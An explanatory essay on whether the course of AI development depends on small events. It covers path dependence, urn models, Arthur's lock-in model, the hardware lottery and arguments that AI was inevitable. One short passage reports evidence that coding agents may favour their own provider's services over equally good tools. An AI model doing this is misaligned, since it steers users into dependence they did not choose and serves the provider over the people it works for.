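# Does the Course of AI Development Depend on Small Events?

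## What it means for a technology's history to depend on small events

People who know the history of artificial intelligence (AI) well disagree about how easily it could have gone differently. In 2017 researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a new design for language software. The technology site TechSpot describes the paper as the groundwork for nearly every major generative AI model since. If it had never appeared, or if nobody had founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, would the AI systems of 2026 be different, and how?

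A small event here is one too minor or too local for an observer's model of the process to include, such as who happens to adopt a technology first. Whether an event is small therefore depends on the model. The founding of a laboratory matters a great deal to its founders, but it is a small event relative to a forecast based only on chip prices and research budgets. An outcome is contingent if it would have been different had some small event gone otherwise.

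Some people think that without a single small event the whole field would have developed differently. Others think that computing power was growing so fast, and so many groups were competing, that somebody would have built much the same systems at about the same time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) does not treat the present state of AI as inevitable, and looks for decision points at which a small change had large effects later. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) holds that many ingredients of machine intelligence turn up repeatedly in nature, but that the particular route to AI on Earth was highly contingent in its details.

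### Some background on AI

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends much more on a very large set of adjustable numbers than on rules written by a programmer. Training means adjusting those numbers little by little, using large amounts of text or other data, until the program's output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most of the operations run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games that perform many simple calculations at once. "Algorithms" refers to the methods for laying out and training the network. A better algorithm can get the same result with fewer operations.

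*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) attributes the rise of modern neural networks to the combination of suitable algorithms, large data sets and GPUs. In its account, better hardware, larger models, growing demand and more software then reinforced one another. Training at the largest scale is expensive, and only a few companies do it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The transformer is an algorithm in this sense. Before 2017 the strongest language models were recurrent neural networks. The explainer *Transformers* says that these read text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and carried a running memory forward, so they trained slowly and lost track of earlier text in long passages. A transformer processes every position at once, using attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw directly on any other. Because no step has to wait for the one before,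 training can be split among a GPU's many processors.

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion at an event reported by the chipmaker NVIDIA. He said the industrial revolution could have run on steam throughout, but with more pain. This is one participant's remark rather than a measurement, but it implies that without the transformer paper, AI would have reached the same point with more difficulty.

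### Four outcomes that can vary separately

Shazeer's comparison concerns the design of AI systems and, by implication, the date at which they become useful. It leaves open which companies would have built them and what people would have done with them. Four outcomes need separate treatment:

- the date at which a given capability arrives
- the technical design, meaning which algorithms run on which chips
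- who leads, among companies and among countries
- how people use and govern the technology, including how much care its developers take over its risks

An event can change one of these and leave the others almost alone. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a speculative piece, imagines a history in which nobody took artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) seriously outside far-future science fiction. In that history the public learns about language models in 2025, a little over two years after the actual release of ChatGPT. The companies in the story lack the early concern with safety that DeepMind and OpenAI had, so governance changes far more than the date does. An invented history isn't evidence, and the author is wary of treating it as such. But it illustrates how "AI would have come anyway" could be true of the date, give or take a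 few years, and still be false of how AI is governed, which readers may care about more.

The answer also depends on how much of the past stays in place when one event is removed. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) says that arguments like the standard one that somebody else would have made the cheap mass-produced car without Henry Ford answer the wrong question. Without Edison, the light bulb would probably still have appeared, because other inventors had the same background knowledge. Mokyr judges that it probably never would have appeared without the Western discovery of electricity. Similarly, a history of AI without the 2017 paper would still contain the GPUs, the data and hundreds of researchers working on language. Removing the semiconductor industry would remove all of these, but that would not be a small event.

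### Replaying the tape

The best-known version of the question comes from biology. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. Gould expected the replay to look nothing like the original, because even a slight and apparently unimportant early change would send evolution down a different path. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris used much of the same evidence to argue the opposite. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he held that evolution repeats itself because there are only so many engineering solutions to the problems that life on Earth presents.

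In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy applied Gould's question to technology. He concluded that if history were replayed, the timing, order and details of inventions could differ a good deal, but the major kinds of technology would tend to appear eventually. Nobody can replay the history of AI, but people can ask what sort of process AI development is, and whether such processes magnify small differences or smooth them away.

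### Sensitive dependence and path dependence

Sensitive dependence is the property of a process in which tiny differences at the start grow until the later states are unrelated. It belongs to the mathematics of chaos, and its popular image is the butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat leads to a tornado in Texas three weeks later. In the strong form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives, the gap between two histories grows exponentially:

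$$|x_t - y_t| \approx |x_0 - y_0|\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $x_0$ and $y_0$ are two nearby starting points, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are their positions at time $t$, and $\lambda > 0$ is the average rate at which they diverge.

A rule simple enough to work by hand shows how a small difference can grow in a chaotic system. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole number in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.3000, it gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Starting from 0.3001, it gives 0.6002, then 0.2004, then 0.4008. The gap doubles at each step, but the two sequences look nearly the same for several steps. By the twelfth step, one is at 0.8 and the other at about 0.21, and from then on knowing one number is almost no help in predicting the other. The gap cannot grow forever, because both numbers must stay between 0 and 1, and chaotic systems in general have a similar limit. The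 rule involves no chance, so starting from exactly 0.3000 always produces the same sequence.

A process is path dependent if its later outcomes depend on past events as well as present conditions. Early random events can change the probabilities of later outcomes without determining them. Scott Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) gives the example of common law, in which judges give weight to earlier decisions but sometimes overturn them.

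The standard toy model is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random, return it, and add another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is maroon, the chance of maroon on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After four maroon draws in a row, it is 5/6. The proportions eventually settle, but they can settle anywhere, so one run may end up 80% maroon and another 63%, even though both started with the same two balls.

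Page lists confusing early path dependence with sensitivity to initial conditions among five common misunderstandings in the field. In a system that is sensitive to initial conditions, a disturbance at almost any time, even a late one, can change the outcome if it has time to grow. In the Pólya urn, the early draws matter most. The first draw changes the share of maroon balls by 17 percentage points, while the hundredth changes it by less than one. Someone who believes that the founding of a laboratory in 2015 mattered enormously, and that no comparable event could matter as much now, is assuming that AI development works something like the urn. If it is instead sensitive to initial conditions, we should expect its course to be as open to change in the next decade as it was in the last.

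Page uses the term "path-dependent" more strictly than most. In the Pólya urn, only the number of past draws of each colour matters, not their order, so Page calls the urn "phat-dependent" (an anagram) rather than path-dependent. The economic historian Paul David (2005), in *Path Dependence*, counts the urn as path-dependent, and this wider usage is the common one.

### What happens next, and where things end up

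Page also distinguishes two ways in which the past can matter. A process has outcome dependence if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It has equilibrium dependence if the place where the process settles in the long run depends on what happened before. (An "equilibrium" here can be a stable mixture of outcomes as well as a single one.)

Two flatmates who take turns washing up are an example of outcome dependence. Who washes tonight depends entirely on who washed last night, but over a year each does half, no matter who started. Which side of the road a country drives on is an example of equilibrium dependence. Either side works, but once most drivers keep to one side, everyone else has reason to do the same, so an early habit can determine the side for centuries.

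A small change to the urn shows the difference between the two. In what Page calls the Balancing Process, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Four maroon draws in a row leave one maroon ball and five brown ones, so the next draw will probably be brown. Every draw alters the odds of the next, just as in the Pólya urn, but the mixture always drifts back towards half and half, so the four maroon draws have no lasting effect. Page observed more generally in a 2005 draft, *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, that history can matter at every moment and still not matter in the long run.

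Page's historical example is the westward expansion of the United States. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone in the previous three years. But people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even if gold had not been discovered there. If Page is right, the gold strike changed when people moved and which routes they took, but not where they eventually went.

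Much of the easily found evidence establishes only outcome dependence. For example, the transformer paper plainly changed what researchers did in 2018, but that doesn't establish that it will still influence AI in 2040, because a Balancing Process would also show a large effect in the year after the event.

Page uses a result in probability theory, the Ergodic Theorem, to explain what someone must show to claim that history matters in the long run. Suppose a process has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and some route, however unlikely, leads from every state to every other. Then the process has a single long-run distribution of outcomes, whatever happened along the way. For history to matter in the long run, at least one of these conditions must fail. An event might change the rules themselves, which is one thing people may mean by a lever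 point in history. Or a choice might cut off a route for good, though Page warns that this is harder to prove than it sounds, because it requires showing that no sequence of later events could lead back. Economists usually look to increasing returns, where the benefit of adopting a technology grows as more people adopt it, but Page disputes that these are either necessary or sufficient.

Page concedes that a process with a very large number of states may take so long to settle that its long-run equilibrium is meaningless as a prediction. If two histories of AI would converge only after 150 years, the difference between them would be effectively permanent for anyone alive today.

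### Two kinds of determinism

Technological determinism here means the view that technologies arrive in roughly a fixed order and form, whatever individuals decide. The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a classic statement of it in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on a single main path of advance, and that no society reaches nuclear power without first passing through electricity.

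Heilbroner's claim was narrower than the label suggests. It concerned the sequence of technologies, and he denied that anyone could draw up a timetable of discoveries. On social effects, he recommended a "soft determinism". Computers would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats, but nobody could tell whether they would bring capitalists or commissars. On the four outcomes, then, he held a firm view about the broad order of designs, a loose one about dates, and a cautious one about use and government.

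The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines physical determinism as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that follows. A person can accept this thesis and still think that history depends on small events. The doubling rule is deterministic, yet a difference of one ten-thousandth in its starting value determines its value twelve steps later. *Historical contingency* (1997) defines contingency without appealing to chance, proposing that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions.

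In *Nature and history*, Jeroen Bouterse (2016) applies the idea to what historians can know. The knowledge that somebody tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 is compatible with both his death and his survival, even if the exact state of the world that morning allowed only one of them. On Bouterse's account, contingency depends on whether the histories compatible with such a description later diverge or converge. The First World War might or might not have come anyway if the archduke had survived. The laws of physics do not settle whether histories diverge, since even a process with real chance in it can converge, as the balancing urn does after any run of luck.

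## The view that small events decide: increasing returns and lock-in

Two histories of a technology converge if the small differences between them fade. People who expect such differences to last usually appeal to increasing returns, where each adoption makes the next more worthwhile. A technology that gets ahead by luck can become the better choice because it is ahead. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once engineers had experience of them in the air. Similarly, a programming language with many users has more ready-made code and more people to ask for help.

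Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. This leaves open which firm that will be. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) treated the start as a series of chance events and worked out what followed. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, the argument went so much against the economics of the day that it took six years and 14 rewrites to reach the journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). That version has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

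### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, can do the same job, as steam and petrol engines could both drive the first cars. People enter the market one at a time, when their old equipment wears out, and each must then choose A or B and keep it. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

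What each technology is worth to a new arrival depends on natural preference and on how many people have already adopted it:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| Type S | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of past adopters, and $r$ and $s$ are the amounts that each past adopter adds for types R and S, respectively. Because R prefers A and S prefers B, $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. Returns are increasing when $r$ and $s$ are positive.

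Arthur imagines an observer who knows all of this except when each person's old equipment will wear out. These dates are the small events of the model. They determine the order of arrival, so to the observer the next person is equally likely to be R or S.

A type S arrival abandons B for A when A is worth more, that is, when $a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B$. Rearranging gives the lead that A needs:

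$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

The right-hand side is the strength of S's natural preference divided by the value of one more past adopter. Similarly, type R chooses B once B's lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$.

A's lead is $d = n_A - n_B$. As long as $d$ lies between the two thresholds, every R chooses A and raises $d$ by one, and every S chooses B and lowers it by one. To the observer, $d$ therefore follows a random walk, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. If $d$ crosses the upper threshold, type S starts choosing A as well, and every later arrival adds to A's lead. The threshold is therefore an absorbing barrier, and there is another on B's side. The explainer *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* identifies this with gambler's ruin, an old problem in which two players bet on coin tosses until one has no money left. One player eventually goes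 broke, and in the same way one technology eventually takes every new adopter.

### An example with numbers

Suppose both types value their preferred technology 5 more than the other, and each past adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. If A leads by 5, a type S arrival finds the two equally good, and we assume they follow their own taste. At a lead of 6, S chooses A. The barriers are therefore at $d = 6$ and $d = -6$.

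Let $P(d)$ be the chance that A eventually wins when its lead is $d$. The next step is equally likely to be up or down, so $P(d)$ is the average of $P(d-1)$ and $P(d+1)$. That makes it a straight line, running from 0 at one barrier to 1 at the other:

$$P(d) = \frac{d + 6}{12}$$

Before anyone has arrived, A's chance of winning is 1/2. It rises to 7/12 if the first adopter is an R and picks A, and falls to 5/12 if the first adopter is an S and picks B. The date on which one person's machine happened to break can therefore make a difference of 1/6 to A's chance.

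Lock-in takes 36 adoptions on average, and from a lead of $d$, the expected number remaining is $36 - d^2$. It can happen after only six if the first six arrivals are all of one type, which has a 1 in 32 chance.

In this model, each adopter who arrives before lock-in raises or lowers A's chance by 1/12, whether they are the first or the thirtieth. Adopters who arrive afterwards have no effect. If AI development resembles this model, a new laboratory could still change the field's direction only if lock-in has not happened, however old the field is.

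The effect of a single event depends on how strong people's own preferences are relative to the benefit of others having adopted the same technology. If the natural preference rises from 5 to 50, the barriers move out to 51. Lock-in then takes 2,601 adoptions on average, and the first adopter's choice shifts the odds by only about two percentage points. If the preference is worth less than the benefit of one past adopter, the first adopter's choice determines everyone else's.

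It also depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. Suppose that 60% of arrivals prefer A instead of half. With the barriers back at 6, the formula for a biased gambler's ruin gives A a 92% chance of winning:

$$\frac{1 - (0.4/0.6)^{6}}{1 - (0.4/0.6)^{12}} \approx 0.92$$

The first adopter can still change A's chance of winning, from about 87% to 95%, but A is likely to win either way. If 70% prefer A, it wins more than 99 times in 100. So although the model was built to explain how accidents decide the outcome, it also implies that they rarely do when one side starts with a clear advantage.

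### When small events average out

If the same people face constant returns, meaning that past adoptions make no difference, every R always chooses A and every S always chooses B. The lead still wanders, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, so A's share is about half a percentage point from 50%.

Some technologies become less attractive as more people adopt them. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, because builders use the best dam sites first. If each past adopter subtracts 1 in the numerical example, then once A leads by 6, even people who naturally prefer A choose B. The barriers now push the lead back towards zero, and it never exceeds 6 however large the market becomes.

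Arthur defines four properties on which these cases differ:

- An outcome is predictable if the observer can make forecasts of market shares in advance whose error shrinks to nothing as the market grows.
- It is ergodic if different sequences of small events almost always lead to the same market shares in the end.
- It is flexible if, at any stage, a slight change in what one technology pays would still alter somebody's later choice.
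- It is efficient if people never end up with options that pay less than equally developed options they passed over.

| Returns to adoption | Long-run result | Predictable | Ergodic | Flexible | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Half each | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diminishing | Half each | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | One takes all | No | No | No | Not necessarily |

Even under increasing returns, the observer knows that one technology will win and can calculate the odds, but nobody can work out from preferences and payoffs which one it will be.

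Flexibility continues to fall over time. In the numerical example, once A's lead reaches 100, a government that wants to bring B back must pay 95 to win over even a person who naturally prefers B. A much smaller payment at the start could have changed the outcome. Arthur therefore argues that the timing of policy matters a great deal under increasing returns and very little under diminishing ones. In the 1989 article, Arthur adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect others to choose A have a reason to choose it themselves.

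A field can get stuck with an inferior technology even when chance plays no part. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and technology A is worth 10 plus 1 for each past adopter, while technology B is worth 8 plus 3 for each past adopter. The first person picks A, because 10 is more than 8. The second does too, because A is now worth 11 and B is still worth 8. Everyone after that also picks A, although from the third person on, each would be better off if everyone before them had chosen B. Rerunning the process would give the same result every time. So showing that a field is stuck with an inferior technology is not enough to show that a small event put it there.

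Increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out. Two spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the cotton industry into the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different qualities of cotton. Arthur's model also leaves out strategy, although companies that own a technology can cut its price, buy a rival or give the product away. He lists strategy among the open questions and says it remains to be shown how much of the real economy behaves as the model describes.

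### The Pólya urn and Page's objection

The Pólya urn is a looser model of the same idea. The chance that the next adopter picks maroon equals maroon's present share, so any share can persist. In Arthur's model, by contrast, one technology ends up with the whole market because the leader eventually attracts more than its share of new adopters.

A more general urn covers both cases by letting the chance of each colour be any function of its current share. A technology with 60% of the market gains share if it attracts 70% of new adopters and loses share if it attracts only 55%. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews this model and credits three groups, one of them Arthur and two colleagues, with finding it independently between 1980 and about 1983. Their independent discovery is a small piece of evidence against the view that small events decide.

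Page uses other urns to support his objection that increasing returns and path dependence can each occur without the other.

His Biased Pólya urn has increasing returns but only one possible long-run outcome. It starts with one maroon ball and two brown. When you draw a maroon ball, you return it and add one ball of each colour. When you draw a brown ball, you return it and add two brown balls in the first round, four in the second, and more in each later round. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time (maroon's chance rises from 1/3 to 2/5 if it is drawn first), so both have increasing returns. But brown's are so much stronger that the urn always fills up with brown in the end, whatever the early draws.

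Page thinks this is what happened with cars. Replying to Arthur, Page argues that petrol had by far the largest increasing returns and would win if history were rerun a million times. The reason given is that you cannot carry electricity in a can. That counts against electric cars, but steam cars burned liquid fuel too. Arthur holds that petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. But a design study from 1970 is weak evidence about what engineers could have built by 1910. The car industry had only one history, and it would look much the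 same whether petrol won by luck or had the odds heavily in its favour.

Page also argues that in many standard cases the real cause of path dependence is that one choice excludes another. Suppose five people can buy either of two kinds of typewriter, or both, at $5 each. Person 1 values a typewriter of either kind at $2, person 2 at $4, and so on up to $10 for person 5, and each sale raises everyone's valuation of that kind by $2. Persons 3, 4 and 5 will buy the first kind immediately. Person 2 will want it after one sale, and person 1 after two. The same is true of the second kind, so everyone eventually owns both, whatever the order of sales. If each person can buy only one typewriter, early sales influence which kind later buyers choose, so the outcome depends on history.

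Arthur's result survives this objection because his model already includes exclusion, since each adopter takes one technology and keeps it. The model fails the Ergodic Theorem's condition that every state be reachable from every other, because once one technology leads by 6, no sequence of arrivals can bring the lead back down. Increasing returns in an industry are not enough to show that an accident determined the winner, though people often draw that conclusion. They must also show that adopters could not simply use both technologies, and that the two were close enough in strength for luck to decide between them.

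### The hardware lottery

In AI research, the adopters are mostly researchers choosing a method and chip companies choosing which calculations to make fast. A popular method gets better software and more suitable chips, which make it more productive. Arthur suggested a variant of his model that fits research well, in which adoption makes improvements to a technology more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so the small events are the discoveries.

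The best-known version of this argument in AI is Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main evidence comes from the history of computing.

Her first case is Charles Babbage, who in 1837 designed an "analytical engine" that could in principle carry out any calculation. Nobody built it, partly because Babbage could not get parts made precisely enough. He died in 1871, and no continuous line of work connects his designs to the modern computer. Others rediscovered ideas such as memory and conditional branching about a century after he designed the engine, when vacuum tubes, already common in radio and radar, made it possible to use them.

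The second case is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before they could make good use of them. They invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. It is the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's numbers. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, a design suited to images. Yet the field at large took about three decades to accept that deep networks, which have many layers, were promising.

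Hooker blames the processors of the time. A conventional processor (CPU) carries out instructions largely one after another and fetches data through a narrow channel. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves many simple calculations that could run at the same time. Researchers were calling for parallel hardware in the early 1980s, and several groups built it, but these groups lacked shared software and a mass market to pay for new generations of chips. In the 2000s researchers began training networks on GPUs, which manufacturers were already selling in large numbers for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

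Hooker calls this a hardware fluke. The games industry was large, but its need for the same kind of arithmetic was a small event in the sense that a forecast of AI made in 1990 would hardly have included the industry.

Software had similar effects. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge and rules of reasoning. The field's main languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logic but were clumsy for neural networks. Some specialised computers of the 1980s, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, also favoured logic programming. The popularity of symbolic AI encouraged people to build tools that suited it, which helped to keep it popular.

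These cases are strong evidence that accidents of hardware can change when an idea succeeds, by decades for neural networks and by a century for Babbage. They are weaker evidence that such accidents change where the field ends up, because both ideas eventually prevailed. Symbolic AI had its own languages, its own machines and most of the researchers, which was about as close to lock-in as AI research had come, and it still lost its dominant position. In Page's terms, the record clearly shows outcome dependence, but it is also compatible with a single long-run equilibrium that hardware delayed.

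This record is biased, though. We recognise Babbage's engine and the early neural networks as good but unlucky ideas because they later succeeded. An equally good idea that never got suitable hardware would look like a bad one. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

She suggests the capsule network as a present-day example of a design held back by hardware. It was introduced in 2017 to improve on how convolutional networks handle rotation and the arrangement of parts in an image. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are best at multiplying large tables of numbers. This shows that the hardware puts the design at a disadvantage, but not that the design would have won without that disadvantage.

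Chip designers have a financial reason to follow existing methods. Hooker reported in 2020 that a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and that the investment paid off only if the chip stayed in use for more than three years. With that much money at risk, designers will favor calculations that are already widely needed. Hooker suspected that the next breakthrough might require a quite different combination of hardware and algorithm. Since then, the main advances have come from ever larger neural networks on chips of the same general kind. This would be expected whether the field was locked in to one approach or had found the best one available.

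### The cost of leaving the path

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, apply the argument to the transformer era. They call the path of machine learning "in many senses arbitrary", a product of hardware lotteries, growing computing power and a culture that rewards record scores on flawed tests. They also explain why researchers find it hard to leave this path. Companies and volunteers have put enormous effort into software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which makes neural networks easy to build, and researchers have spent years gaining a feel for how to make them work. Someone developing a rival method, such as one based on Bayesian statistics, has neither advantage and can expect less interest from colleagues even if the method works.

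These are increasing returns of the kind in Arthur's model. Fishman and Hancox-Li frame this as a choice between exploring new methods and exploiting known ones. Each time a field exploits known methods, doing so again becomes easier, so exploring becomes less attractive by comparison.

Fishman and Hancox-Li give weaker evidence that the path is arbitrary than that it is hard to leave. One of their examples is the spiking neural network, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as those in the brain do. Spiking networks use much less energy, but researchers never adopted them widely, largely because they are awkward to run on standard hardware. Another example is metric learning, the task of teaching a program which items are similar. New methods kept appearing to beat old ones, but only because they had received more computing power and more careful tuning. After allowing for the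 growth in computing power, the field made very little progress in a decade. This shows that a method can win for reasons unrelated to its merit, but also that the choice of method made little difference to the results. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention a similar finding for transformers in image recognition, where an older design came close once engineers had given it the same refinements. If rival designs perform about equally, accidents can easily decide which one the field adopts, but the choice also matters less.

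They accept that the only way to find out whether another approach would do better is to put similar time and effort into it. Nobody has done that for any of the main alternatives.

### Lock-in to AI tools

A newer version of the argument concerns software development tools. AI coding agents plan, write, test and correct software over many steps. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* builds on Arthur and Hooker to propose a "software engineering lottery", in which the skills, tools and working practices that organisations already have influence which kinds of coding agent succeed. Once a company has fitted its tests, procedures and stored knowledge to one provider's models, switching becomes expensive. The paper calls this software production lock-in. Such a company depends on its provider for the ability to make and change programs, as well as for the programs it already runs.

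There are early signs of concentration among coding agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of adoption. Its authors see a winner-takes-all pattern emerging, like the one earlier researchers found among tools for building websites, but add that it is still early to judge. However, four products still share the market, whereas Arthur describes a single winner, and their combined share could be just as high if they were simply the best products.

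Coding agents may also add a source of increasing returns that Arthur did not consider, because they make technical choices themselves. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that language models can favour particular tools even when others would work equally well. If an agent repeatedly chooses its own provider's services, a program could come to depend on that provider without anyone deciding that it should. The paper identifies no earlier work on whether such choices persist as the agent adds further parts to a program, so this route to lock-in is so far only a possibility.

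Page's point about exclusion makes lock-in more plausible for the chips and basic design of the largest models than for the products people use from day to day. A company that spends most of its computing budget on training one large model cannot use that budget for a different design, and a chip designer has limited room on a chip. A programmer, however, can subscribe to two coding agents and use both in the same afternoon. Lock-in could still occur among products where companies have reorganized their work around one of them.

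### A few people at a few moments

The adopters in Arthur's model are anonymous, and none of them matters more than another before lock-in. Some critics of technological determinism argue instead that influence over history follows a power law, with a few people and moments accounting for most of it. On this view, the broad pattern of technological progress is a poor guide, because everything may depend on what one person does at a critical time.

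The usual example is Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, opposed the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a submarine under attack. A nuclear war might have followed if either had acted differently, although Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

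Cases like Petrov's show that very large outcomes can depend on one person, but it is less clear whether they show anything about how technologies develop. A missile launch is irreversible, however much restraint other officers show. But if one researcher fails to make an invention, another can make it the next year. Petrov's decision did not affect the design of computers or the order of inventions, except that a nuclear war might have ended the whole process. For AI, the comparable event would be an irreversible accident or act of misuse. Its likelihood may well depend on individuals, but such an event concerns how people use and govern AI rather than how it develops.

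Other examples involve technology, but they too mostly concern how it is used. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned many people against nuclear power, and Germany has since closed all of its reactors, though engineers still know how to build them. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect there, in part because Chinese needs thousands of characters while European languages need a few dozen letters. This difference in use was large, but the writing system that helped cause it was not a small event.

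Even if credit for a field's progress follows a power law, with a handful of scientists receiving most of it, that doesn't show what would have happened without them. If two people are about to make the same discovery, the first to publish gets the citations, even if the discovery would otherwise have come a month later.

Unequal influence matters when combined with increasing returns. In the numerical example, an ordinary first adopter who picks A raises A's chance of winning from 1/2 to 7/12. A first adopter who buys enough to count as three people raises it to 3/4, and one who counts as six decides the outcome alone. Ransom Olds may have played a similar part for petrol cars. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest AI models, so a design choice by any one of them matters far more than one by an ordinary research group.

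## The view that AI would have arrived anyway: prerequisites, competition and independent discovery

People who think AI would have arrived anyway point to competition among the same few companies. They argue that if one company holds back, a rival with the same goal will build the technology.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, state this view about as strongly as anyone has. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers may delay the water, but it will still reach the valley floor. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They have a commercial interest in being believed, since they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs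 there.

### The Mechanize argument

The argument begins with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. The telescope required lens grinding, and electric lighting in homes required a way to generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues call the network of these dependencies the tech tree, a term from strategy games, and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

They add that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained the model two years later.

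The last step in the argument is that a country that refuses a technology with quick and very large economic or military benefits will fall behind the countries that accept it. Because a machine could in principle do any task, Barnett and colleagues expect AI to bring such benefits almost everywhere. They conclude that AI that can fully replace workers is inevitable, and that nobody can settle for AI that only assists workers. In their example, a vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room faster, but every room still needs a person, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

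Barnett and colleagues treat two of the four outcomes, the design of AI and its use, as largely settled. They are less firm about the date. They accept that barriers can delay the change, and they describe their own choice as whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. They say little about who will lead.

A small calculation shows why competition could make any one company replaceable. Suppose each of $n$ groups, working alone, would take $T$ years on average to find some result, and its chance of success is the same every month. Now remove the group that actually got there first. The others were still searching, and on average one of them succeeds after a further

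$$\frac{T}{n-1}\ \text{years.}$$

This is the counterfactual delay, or how much later the same result would have come without the person or organisation that produced it. If $T$ is ten years, the delay is ten years with two groups, one year with 11 groups and about ten weeks with 51. But the formula assumes that the groups search independently. If they all lack the same idea, or the same law stops them all, extra groups shorten the delay much less.

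### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cloning

One objection to this view is that people have held other technologies back. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and nobody clones human beings. Barnett and colleagues respond to each case separately.

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. They consider a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, a fairer test. Nuclear weapons are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional ones, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite failed attempts to control other technologies. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong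 encryption as a munition, and its restrictions collapsed within five years.

They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. But they reply that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago.

The exceptions that Barnett and colleagues make are principled, rather than fitted to the record afterwards, if they rest on something people could have checked before they knew the outcome. The exception for nuclear power passes this test easily, since people in 1960 knew that a coal-fired power station produced the same electricity.

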